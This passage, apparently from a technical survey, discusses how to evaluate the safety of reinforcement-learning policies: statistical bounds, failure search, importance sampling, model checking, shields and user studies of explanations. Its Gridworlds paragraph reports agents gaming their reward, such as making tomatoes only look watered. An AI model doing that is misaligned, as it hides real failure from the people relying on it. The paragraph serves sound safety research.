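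The formula also assumes that the test episodes resemble deployment. If 5% of real deliveries pass someone on crutches and the simulator contains no crutches, the robot could hit every such person and still pass any number of tests. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the robot detect unfamiliar situations and hand over control. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about such detection in its list for developers. One drone developer answered that the system measures how far each observation lies from the training data. Another had no complete answer and assumed that some detector would already be on board. The list helps expose gaps like this, but developers still have to test whether the detector works.

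### Turning bounds into decisions

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use such bounds to decide whether a customer should accept a policy from a vendor. They assume the vendor keeps the policy secret, so the customer can only send it observations and receive actions. An episode is a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if the total cost exceeds the customer's budget. Counting incomplete tasks as failures prevents a policy from looking safe just because its episodes end early.

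If some test episodes fail, the bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. For k failures, it is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals the permitted error, which is 5% for a 95% bound. With no failures, this gives the formula above. CORE-RL uses 90% confidence and accepts a policy if the bound is at most 5%, which takes the following number of episodes:

| Failures | Episodes needed to pass | Observed failure rate |
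|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

GS and colleagues suggest that customers start with a small test and add episodes while the policy can still pass. This saves time but makes a bad policy more likely to pass. A policy that fails in just over 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of passing after 45 episodes. If the customer checks again after 77 and 105 episodes, the policy's chance of passing at least once rises to about 18%. Customers who want to test in stages need a stricter bound at each stage.

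In their own experiments, the researchers ran a fixed 10,000 episodes for each of 12 policies. They had trained these with PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrangian penalty for cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The cost budget was 100 per episode. Only two policies passed, both trained with TRPO and the penalty. The table shows them with three of the policies that failed:

| Task | Training method | Did not complete task | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
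|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO with penalty | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car | TRPO with penalty | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point Goal | PPO with penalty | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | 8.38% | Fail |
| Point Goal | TRPO with penalty | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The combined definition of failure affects some of these results. The PPO policy for Point Goal would have passed on cost alone, but it too often failed to reach the goal. The Car policy had an observed failure rate below 5% but failed because its upper bound was slightly above the limit, so it might pass a longer test.

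The results also depend heavily on the budget. The two successful policies were trained with an average cost limit of 25 but averaged about 29 and 30 in testing. They passed because the test allowed a cost of 100 in each episode. Across tests with small disturbances, reducing the budget from 100 to 25 raised the average upper bound from 3.3% to 47.5% for the Point Goal policy and from 3.2% to 79.5% for the Ant policy.

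#### Noise, attacks and training runs

GS and colleagues also tested policies under conditions that differed from training. Random noise scaled to 5% of each input's range raised the failure rate of the successful Point Goal policy from 2.9% to 38.9%. Noise in the policy's actions made almost no difference, even at 10%. A customer with slightly inaccurate sensors would therefore be wrong to rely on the 2.9% figure, even though it is based on 10,000 episodes.

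The same policy passed every test against "adversarial" disturbances, which are supposed to be the most harmful of a given size. Adversarial disturbances of up to 6% in its inputs left its failure rate at 2.9%, but uniform random noise of 5% raised it to 25.2%. An effective adversary should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either the attack was weak or the two percentages use different scales. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that the policy can withstand the worst disturbances.

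The researchers trained only one policy for each combination of algorithm and task. Their bounds therefore apply to those 12 networks, and another network trained with the same algorithm might get a different result.

#### Bounds on an average

For an average cost, the researchers use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent episodes and a known range of possible costs:

upper bound = measured average + (highest possible cost − lowest possible cost) × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

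Here δ is the permitted error. For the successful Point Goal policy, the bound was 44.3 after 10,000 episodes, compared with a measured average of 29.3. With 100 episodes, it would have been about 179. The range is wide because the formula must allow for rare, very unsafe episodes like those of policy B, which gets stuck in the danger zone. The corresponding lower bound on the Point Goal policy's reward was −278, which is correct but too loose to be useful, since the average was 21.7.

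### Searching for failures

Most episodes in random tests cover situations the policy handles well. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. They sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

Training a failure predictor requires examples of failures. One agent, a simulated humanoid trained for up to 300,000 episodes, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so it provided hardly any. The researchers therefore used failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, already recorded during training. This works if the finished agent has trouble in similar situations to its predecessors, but the predictor may miss an entirely new weakness.

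The researchers tested the search on five humanoid agents and five that drove a simulated car. The first two rows of the next table give the median number of episodes needed to find one failure. The other rows give the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
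| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, finding a failure by random testing would have taken about three days of computing on average. The search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions of failures from training, was often much faster than random testing. But it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle those cases.

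Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In a long random test, 36 of them had no failures, so the test could not show which was safest. Guided testing identified a version that was over three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found failures in a commercial autonomous trucking system where random testing found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which could help engineers find the cause.

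### From found failures to a failure rate

A search for failures chooses situations for being dangerous, so 20 collisions in 100 episodes show that the robot can collide, but not that its collision rate in the ward is 20%. If the search finds no collisions, the 3% bound still doesn't apply, because it requires a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. The result shows only that one method failed to find a collision. To estimate a rate from a search, engineers have to correct for how they chose the situations.

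The standard correction is importance sampling. Each test episode gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in deployment ÷ probability of the situation in the test

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of failed episodes) ÷ (number of episodes)

Suppose there is a bed in the corridor in 1% of real episodes, and the robot collides in 10% of these. In the other 99%, it collides in 1 episode in 10,000. Its true collision rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%. An engineer runs 1,000 test episodes, half of them with a bed. About 50, or 5%, end in a collision. Each episode with a bed has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the weights of the 50 collisions add up to 1, and the estimated collision rate is 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%.

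The small remaining difference comes from collisions without a bed. The engineer will probably see none in 500 such episodes, but a single one would have a weight of 1.98 and would almost triple the estimate. For this reason, the best test for estimating a rate differs from the best search. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if engineers choose situations in proportion to

probability in deployment × √(probability of failure)

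To estimate the collision rate in this example, an engineer should put a bed in about 24% of the test episodes and use ordinary corridors for the rest. If the engineer only wants to see a collision, every episode should have a bed.

The correction also requires the test to include every type of situation in which the robot could fail. If the engineer never tests ordinary corridors, no weight can account for the collisions there. If the chance of testing them is very small, most tests will miss those collisions and give an estimate that is too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this with a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. Adaptive methods keep moving their samples towards failures they have already found, so they can easily overlook the third region and give a biased estimate.

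#### Weighted estimates for trained robots

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted tests to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure efficiently. A four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. The rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000 after further training on difficult terrain and the addition of a second network that controlled when the robot used the new policy.

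Weighted estimates are much less certain when there are only a few tests. The same researchers ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm picked up a banana and put it down elsewhere. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% for their method and 8.5% for the strongest alternative. Because the trials had unequal weights, a standard formula counts them as equivalent to about 12 unweighted trials. This conversion is only a rough guide to the error in a failure rate, but He and colleagues also describe these estimates as imprecise. Twelve unweighted trials with no failures would give an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

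The network that predicts failures in this study gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. The scores only rank situations by risk, because the network's training data contained a higher share of failures than occurs in practice. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a 30% chance of failure, and averaging the scores would not give a failure rate.

Engineers also need a bound on the weighted estimate, and the Clopper–Pearson method doesn't apply because the failures have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples.

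### Calculating the probability of reaching an unsafe state

Probabilistic model checking calculates a failure probability without running test episodes. It requires a formal model of the environment that lists every state, every action and the probability of each next state. Engineers combine this model with the trained policy and specify a property to check, such as "the probability of a collision is below 1%". A property can also concern the route, such as the probability that a robot reaches the drop-off point without first entering a sterile area.

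Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain how to do this for a policy that chooses actions at random. Their program starts from the initial state and asks the policy for the probability of each action. It adds every state that those actions could lead to, then repeats the process from each new state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

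P(s, s′) = sum over actions a of (probability that the policy chooses a in s) × (probability that a leads from s to s′)

A model checker called Storm then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a state from which the policy can never reach one. In every other state, it is the average of the probabilities in the next states, weighted by how likely each next state is.

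Suppose the model of the hospital has four states: the corridor is clear, a person is near, the robot has collided, or it has delivered the parcel. From a clear corridor, the robot delivers the parcel with probability 0.10 at each step, meets a person with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays in a clear corridor. Near a person, the policy stops with probability 0.98 and drives on with probability 0.02. If it stops, the person always walks past. If it drives on, it collides with probability 0.25, so the overall probability of a collision at that step is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Let x be the probability of an eventual collision from a clear corridor and y the probability when a person is near:

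x = 0.85x + 0.05y

y = 0.005 + 0.995x

Solving these equations gives x ≈ 0.25% and y ≈ 0.75%. The solution has no sampling error, and the method works equally well for much rarer collisions. Showing by testing that the collision rate is at most 0.25%, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,200 episodes without a collision.

#### What the model leaves out

The calculated collision probability is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. If 1% of people walk into the robot after it has stopped, the true probability is about 0.73%, almost three times the calculated value. The model doesn't include this event, so Storm can't detect the error, and no confidence bound from the calculation covers it. Engineers have to compare the model with records from the real corridor. If those records include only a few hundred encounters with people, the model's probabilities will have the kind of uncertainty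 that testing would have left in the failure rate.

The model also has to represent the policy correctly. An earlier method simplified stochastic policies by assuming that they always take their most likely action. Gross and Spieker compared this with their own method on a version of the game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 with the simplification and 1 when the model included every action that the policy might take.

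The property had no time limit, so a collision probability of 1 could come from small risks adding up rather than from quick collisions. For example, a 0.1% chance of a collision on each level leads to a 99.3% chance of at least one collision over 5,000 levels. In another game, with the property limited to 100 steps, both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84.

Model checking can also show what is possible in an environment. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how Storm can find the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. If the lowest possible collision probability in the hospital model is 2%, training cannot reduce it to 1%, and the hospital would have to change the corridor or the robot. The highest probability is less helpful for judging a particular policy. It was 1 for all four properties that Gross and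 Spieker tested, including the desirable one of reaching the other side of a road. Their trained policy reached the other side with a probability of only 0.7.

The number of states limits this method, but the size of the network hardly does, because the program uses only the policy's actions. The Crazy Climber model had 40,960 states and took 22 minutes to build and check. The hospital robot's observation consists of two distances and two directions. If engineers round each distance to one of 100 values and each direction to one of 36, there are about 13 million combinations. The method also needs a policy without memory and a finite set of states and actions. A real robot's positions are continuous, so engineers have to round them, which adds another difference between the model and the corridor.

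In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker also use model checking as a starting point for explanations. They collect the states relevant to a safety property and examine which parts of the policy's network tend to be active together in those states.

### Whether the rule covers what people call unsafe

Tests, searches and proofs can all show that the robot rarely comes within a metre of a person without stopping, but they can't show that one metre is the right limit. If the robot speeds past patients just outside that distance, running more test episodes with the same limit would not reveal the problem.

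In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small test environments around this difficulty, called *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also scores it with a hidden performance function, which expresses what the designers really want. In one environment, the agent has to water tomatoes and gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also move to a square that makes all the tomatoes look watered, but the performance function counts only those that really are. In another, the shortest route to a goal involves pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. This doesn't affect the reward, but the performance function subtracts points for it.

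Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms. In the environments where the reward and the hidden function differ, the agents generally earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden function. A policy can therefore succeed at what it was trained to do and still be unsafe by its designers' standards. A safety score based on the same incomplete reward would not detect this.

Engineers can copy the idea by scoring a policy with a cost function that its developers did not use in training. CORE-RL allows this because the customer defines the cost function, and the vendor may have trained the policy for a different objective. But a separate cost function is not necessarily better. Designers can list everything that might go wrong in a grid with one box but not in a hospital, where a customer may forget the same things as the vendor. The hidden functions in the gridworlds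 also reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them, so they aren't evidence of whether other people would agree.

#### Risk scores and ratings of danger

Driving researchers have several automatic scores that they could compare with people's judgments. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) uses the shortest time to a collision, the average time to a collision, and the number of video frames in which a collision is less than three seconds away. In its simplest form,

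time to collision = distance to the other vehicle ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

A car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A car 3 metres behind the lorry and travelling at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. A score based on time to collision therefore rates the second car as perfectly safe, although most passengers would probably be frightened in it.

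He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected the kind of data needed to check such scores. They showed 2,164 people videos of motorway events, 105 in all, such as a vehicle merging in front of an automated car and then braking hard. Participants watched each event as a series of short clips and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip, which gave 141,628 ratings.

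The researchers used these ratings to estimate how the sense of danger rose and fell during each event. They checked the method on nine driving simulator events for which 25 people had rated danger continuously. The estimates differed from the continuous ratings by an average of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. Peak heart rate correlated negatively with peak estimated danger (−0.35), so it would have been a poor substitute for asking people, although nine events are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

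Clips with the same peak rating sometimes differed in how long the danger seemed to last. He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the estimated danger from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on signs of conflict with other vehicles while the danger was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling. A formula that gives every cue a fixed weight may therefore match people's judgments in one phase of an event but not the other.

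People's ratings can also be wrong. Passengers may find hard braking frightening when it is the safest action, and they can't see a failing sensor. If a cost signal differs from the ratings, engineers need to find out which better predicts injuries and near-misses. Ratings are most useful for finding types of danger the cost signal's designers forgot to include.

The automated car in this study followed scripted manoeuvres rather than a learned policy. Researchers do not appear to have run a similar study of learned policies, so there is little evidence on whether the costs in benchmarks such as Safety-Gymnasium match what people consider dangerous. Such a study need not be large. Researchers could randomly choose 100 episodes in which a policy incurred no cost and ask people whether anything in them looked dangerous. If nobody saw any danger, the 95% upper bound on the share of zero-cost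 episodes that look dangerous would be 3%. If people saw danger in even a few episodes, the benchmark's designers could use those to identify what their rule for assigning costs leaves out.

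## Whether explanations help people judge and improve safety

A policy can score well on safety and still do something dangerous that its cost signal doesn't measure, so a hospital may also want people to inspect the policy. Researchers often recommend explanations for this, and the subtitle of one paper calls safety "a Product of Explainability". That phrase could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that explainable policies do less harm, that explanations help people notice an unsafe policy, or that they help people repair one.

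### Safer policies, better detection and better repairs

To find out whether explainable policies are safer, researchers would train readable and opaque policies for the same task and compare their costs in the same situations. They would need many policies of each kind, because one decision tree could be safer than one neural network by luck. They would also need to compare returns, because a robot that never moves incurs no cost but doesn't do its task either. A readable policy can still be unsafe. For example, the rule "always drive on" is easy to understand, but a robot that followed it would run into people.

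To test whether explanations help people notice danger, researchers could show two groups a mix of safe and unsafe policies without saying which is which. One group would see explanations and the other only ordinary recordings. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as detections. For example, the group with explanations might reject 8 of 10 unsafe policies and 6 of 10 safe ones, while the other group rejects 6 of 10 unsafe policies and 2 of 10 safe ones. In that case, the explanations would have led to more detections, but they would also have made people more suspicious of every policy and worse at telling safe policies from unsafe ones.

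*Decisions that Explain Themselves* used part of this design. The researchers overrode the agent's decisions at 10 time steps in each task to test whether developers could detect the abnormal actions. They also asked developers to rate how much the explanations helped them find an agent's limitations, but these ratings measure the developers' opinions rather than whether they found the limitations.

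To test whether explanations help engineers repair a faulty policy, researchers could give all the engineers the same tools and a fixed amount of time, but give only half of them the explanation. The researchers would then measure how much the policy's cost and return changed in situations the engineers had not seen while they worked.

### Choosing the safer of two agents

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, the paper with the subtitle quoted above, explain a policy with two values for each action. The task value is the expected return. The risk value is the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

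risk value of a in s = E[c_t + γc_(t+1) + γ²c_(t+2) + …]

The researchers estimate both values from an agent's recorded behaviour, so they don't need access to its network. They add the values to a graph from their earlier method, CAPS, which groups similar states into nodes with English labels and shows the agent's actions as arrows. If the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow is also labelled as a task or safety decision. For the hospital robot, the node "person within a metre" might show a high risk value for driving on and have an arrow for stopping that is labelled as a safety decision.

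The user study had 270 participants and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It compared the values alone, the CAPS graph alone and the full xSRL graph. It tested each explanation on three agents with different safety methods, which made nine conditions of 30 people. Participants answered questions about an unprotected agent and a protected one, both under an attack that forced harmful actions. They predicted what each agent would do in a high-risk state, explained why, and judged whether it would reach the goal safely. They then chose the safer agent.

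| Explanation | Correct about the unprotected agent | Correct about the protected agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective explanation, but its lead over the plain graph is small. The difference of 3.7 percentage points for protected agents is about 10 of 270 answers, which could easily be chance. When people were asked to choose the safer agent, 73 of 90 were right with xSRL and 76 of 90 with the plain graph. The risk values therefore didn't noticeably help people choose the safer agent, even though they seem best suited to that task.

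Almost all of the graph's advantage over the values alone in that choice came from one of the three agents. For that agent, 83% of people with the graph chose correctly, compared with 40% of those with only the values. For the other two agents, the two groups' results were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

The researchers present the first three questions as a test of trust, but all four had correct answers, so the study measured more than trust or satisfaction. It is still weak evidence that the explanations help people notice danger. Before answering, participants watched one video in which the agent failed under attack and another in which it succeeded with a safety patch. Anyone who remembered the videos could choose the safer agent without reading the explanation, and the study had no group without explanations to show how many would have done so. Participants also knew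 they were looking for a difference between two agents, whereas a safety officer usually has to decide whether a single robot is acceptable.

The study also tested whether people understand agents better when their safety policy is separate from their task policy. With xSRL, accuracy was 81.1% and 78.9% for the two agents with separate policies and 72.2% for the one without. With the plain graph, the corresponding figures were 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, but these average 64.5%, not the 73.7% reported elsewhere in the paper. At least one figure must be wrong, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

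The xSRL graphs also represented the agents only roughly. They matched 63.4% of the actions of an unprotected agent that was not under attack, but only 32% to 34% of the actions of the protected agents. The normalised error in the risk values ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%. The paper's introduction says this error is below 33.5%, which is true of only one of the five agents tested.

### Patching an agent with its own risk values

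Shefin and colleagues also used the risk values to find weaknesses in an agent and protect it. They recorded 500 episodes, identified the states with high risk values and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. At an attack rate of 50%, this reduced the agent's safety by about 72%, where safety is the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. They then added a shield that replaced the agent's chosen action with one from a separate safety policy whenever the chosen action's risk value exceeded a limit. Agents with the shield withstood the same attack much better.

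The results support using risk estimates in shields, but they don't show that explanations help engineers. The shield uses the numerical risk value and would work equally well without the graph. In these experiments, nobody repaired an agent by reading an explanation.

The test may also be too favourable, because the same risk estimates determine where the attack takes place and when the shield intervenes. If the estimates miss a dangerous state, the attack won't test it and the shield won't protect the agent there.

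### Explaining a shield with small trees

A shield can itself be hard to understand because it is often a table listing the allowed actions for thousands of states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces this table with decision trees that people can consult one at a time.

They first use model checking to calculate the risk of each action. This is the probability of breaking the safety rule within a chosen number of steps if the agent takes that action and then always acts as safely as possible. The risk value in xSRL instead assumes the agent keeps following its own policy. They then compare each risk with a limit and sort the states into four categories. The hospital examples below assume a limit of 1%.

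| Category | Risk of the actions | Hospital example | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the limit | The corridor is empty | Every action |
| Critical | Some within the limit, some above it | A person is just ahead, so stopping is safe but driving on is not | Only actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | All above the limit, but the rule is still unbroken | A runaway bed is rolling towards the robot | Only the least risky action |
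| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | The robot has hit someone | No action |

A Level 1 tree explains which category a state belongs to. A Level 2 tree explains which actions the shield allows in a group of critical or dangerous states. If someone asks why the shield blocked a particular action, a Level 3 tree shows likely sequences of events that lead from that action to a violation.

In the paper's example, a moving agent is 4 metres from an object. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The Level 2 tree allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The Level 3 tree shows that keeping the same speed would reduce the gap to 2 metres, and the agent would then collide within two steps even if it braked.

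The researchers tested the method on a grid of slippery ice, a simulated motorway and an aircraft that must follow the centre line while taxiing. The next table gives the sizes for the motorway and the aircraft, with averages for Level 2.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in Level 1 | Nodes in a Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
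| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest task, the Level 1 tree has about 4,000 times fewer nodes than the table has entries. Most of this reduction comes from using a tree instead of a table, since a single tree for the whole shield has only 555 nodes. Together, the Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree have about 102 nodes, roughly a fifth as many as the single tree. In three of the six tasks, however, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree. To check the entire shield, an inspector has to read the Level 1 tree and a separate Level 2 tree for every group of critical or dangerous states.

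Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work, so they have not tested whether people understand the trees. The trees also don't make the agent safer, because the shield blocks the same actions whether or not anyone reads the explanation. They don't explain the learned policy either. If the shield allows four actions, the trees don't show which one the network will choose or why.

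### Approving rules that permit failure

Before a hospital relies on a readable shield, someone has to check that its rules prevent harm. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do a similar task. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent". They had found 25 papers claiming that temporal logic was interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

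The 62 participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that followed them would win, whether some plans that followed them would still lose, or whether no plan could follow them. Each person answered 30 questions, with the rules written as formulas, English text or decision trees.

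On average, people answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score 50% on average, more than the average participant. People tended to approve the rules, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Approving a rule that allows a loss is the worse kind of error in a safety check, because the approved system can fail.

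Participants preferred the English text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats. The length of the rules (17 to 49 symbols) didn't significantly predict accuracy either. Siu and colleagues did see a slight trend towards more errors with more complex rules, so a wider range of sizes might have revealed an effect. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that shortening a rule or drawing it as a tree is enough to make it easy to check. Looking up one state in a Level 1 tree is probably easier than this task, but approving a whole shield requires people to think about everything it allows.

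People were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those who knew more about formal methods had somewhat higher scores, with a correlation of 0.28. The 13 participants with the most experience were very confident, even when they were wrong. A hospital therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

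In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. The 55 participants judged whether rules were valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Two groups had to draw example runs before they answered: three winning runs to call a rule valid, or one losing run to call it invalid. For one of these groups, the software also checked that the runs followed the rule.

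| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No example runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up on the task. The groups that drew examples took about twice as long. A likely problem is that three winning runs don't prove a rule valid, since a single losing run is enough to make it invalid. When a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that followed it. They had apparently found real ways to win but missed the way to lose. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining a "suicidal" robot that wanted to be caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest software that looks for such cases and shows them to people.

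Both studies concerned rules for planning movements, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the general claim that people can judge a system's safety from readable rules, and neither study supported it.

### Finding the cause of a known fault

Engineers often know that an agent has failed and need to find out why. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search recordings of an agent for specific clips, such as those in which a simulated car starts in the top lane behind another vehicle. The researchers built a faulty driver by combining two policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other vehicles.

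Thirteen graduate students saw two clips of the fault, learned that the car was trying to collide, and had to find out what triggered this. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched clips that the HIGHLIGHTS method selected. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger, but one had done so from the first two clips, before using the tool. Six ASQ-IT users revised their first ideas, compared with one HIGHLIGHTS user.

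This is encouraging but limited evidence that searching recordings helps people diagnose a fault. The task was relatively favourable to the tool, because the tool's menus included both conditions that made up the fault's trigger. An engineer would have more trouble with a trigger the menus could not express, such as a reflection on the road. The students also knew about the fault from the start and did not have to fix it, so their results don't show whether the tool helps people notice danger or repair a policy.

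In its hypotheses, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also treats accuracy in recognising the causes of failures as a separate outcome from satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

### Combining safety and explainability in one score

Someone who has to choose between several policies may want a single number that covers both safety and explainability. The simplest option is a weighted sum:

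combined score = w × safety + (1 − w) × explainability

Suppose a hospital tests three robots for 20,000 episodes each. Safety is the share of episodes without a collision, and explainability is the share of actions that staff predict correctly in a user study. Each has a weight of 0.5.

| Policy | Collisions | 95% upper bound on collision rate | Safety | Explainability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
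| Short tree | 600 | 3.2% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Longer tree | 10 | 0.085% | 0.9995 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Network | 2 | 0.031% | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The short tree ranks first and the network last, although the tree's collision rate is 300 times higher. At 100 deliveries a day, the tree would hit someone about three times a day.

The short tree stays ahead of the network until safety has about 96% of the weight, because their safety scores, 0.97 and 0.9999, are almost equal on this scale. The hospital could instead use a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold reduction in collisions adds the same amount. If a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 scores 1 and a collision in every episode scores 0, the short tree's safety score falls to 0.38, and the network overtakes it once safety has about 53% of the weight. The ranking therefore depends on the scale, which readers of the final score may never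 see.

*ACTER* (2024) explains a failure, such as a crash, by searching for alternative actions that would have prevented it in the recorded episode. Every explanation must meet this requirement. The method then keeps a range of explanations that make different trade-offs between four other properties, such as how few actions they change. The paper argues against using a single weighted objective because people would have to tune the weights and would get only one solution at a time.

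The hospital could treat its robots the same way. If it requires an upper bound on the collision rate of at most 0.1%, the short tree fails, however readable it is. The longer tree and the network pass, and the hospital can then decide whether the longer tree's greater explainability is worth its higher collision rate. Without this limit, if the hospital removed only policies that were worse than another on both measures, all three would remain, because the short tree is the most explainable.

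The drawbacks of a fixed limit are that someone has to choose it and that it can pass a policy with a bound of 0.099% but fail one with 0.101%. Publishing the bound alongside the pass or fail result lets other hospitals apply their own limits. A hospital that has to justify its robots' decisions to patients could also set a minimum for explainability.

One argument for a combined score is that people may be able to prevent more accidents with a policy they understand. If so, the benefit should appear in the collision rate under human supervision, which the hospital can measure directly. If a supervisor prevented 80% of the short tree's collisions, its rate would fall from 3% to 0.6%, still six times the limit.

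## Comparing scores across environments and agents

A hospital that runs three robots through the same 20,000 episodes can compare their scores directly. Researchers more often want to compare scores from studies that used different environments, agents, questions and budgets. A better score may come from an easier test, and adjusting for this can change which agent ranks first.

### Correcting for guessing

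In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who watched videos identified the agent's goal 53% of the time. In the study of readable rules by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, the most accurate group judged 67% of the rules correctly. The second figure is higher, but those participants chose between two answers, while people in the Ms. Pac-Man study chose among four. If p is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing,

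corrected accuracy = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The next table also includes the earlier rule study by Siu and colleagues, which offered three answer choices.

| Task | Options | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a goal from videos | 4 | 53.0% | 0.37 |
| Identify a goal from reward forecasts | 4 | 34.9% | 0.13 |
| Identify a goal from next-action sentences | 4 | 28.7% | 0.05 |
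| Identify a goal from saliency maps | 4 | 22.5% | −0.03 |
| Judge rules after drawing examples with feedback | 2 | 67% | 0.34 |
| Judge rules, first study | 3 | 45% | 0.18 |

The videos now score slightly higher than the rules (0.37 versus 0.34), but the difference is too small to rank one above the other. The correction also divides the margin of error by 1 − c, which makes it a third larger with four options and twice as large with two.

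The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options. Someone who rules out two of the four goals and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, so their corrected accuracy is 0.33 even though they never know the answer.

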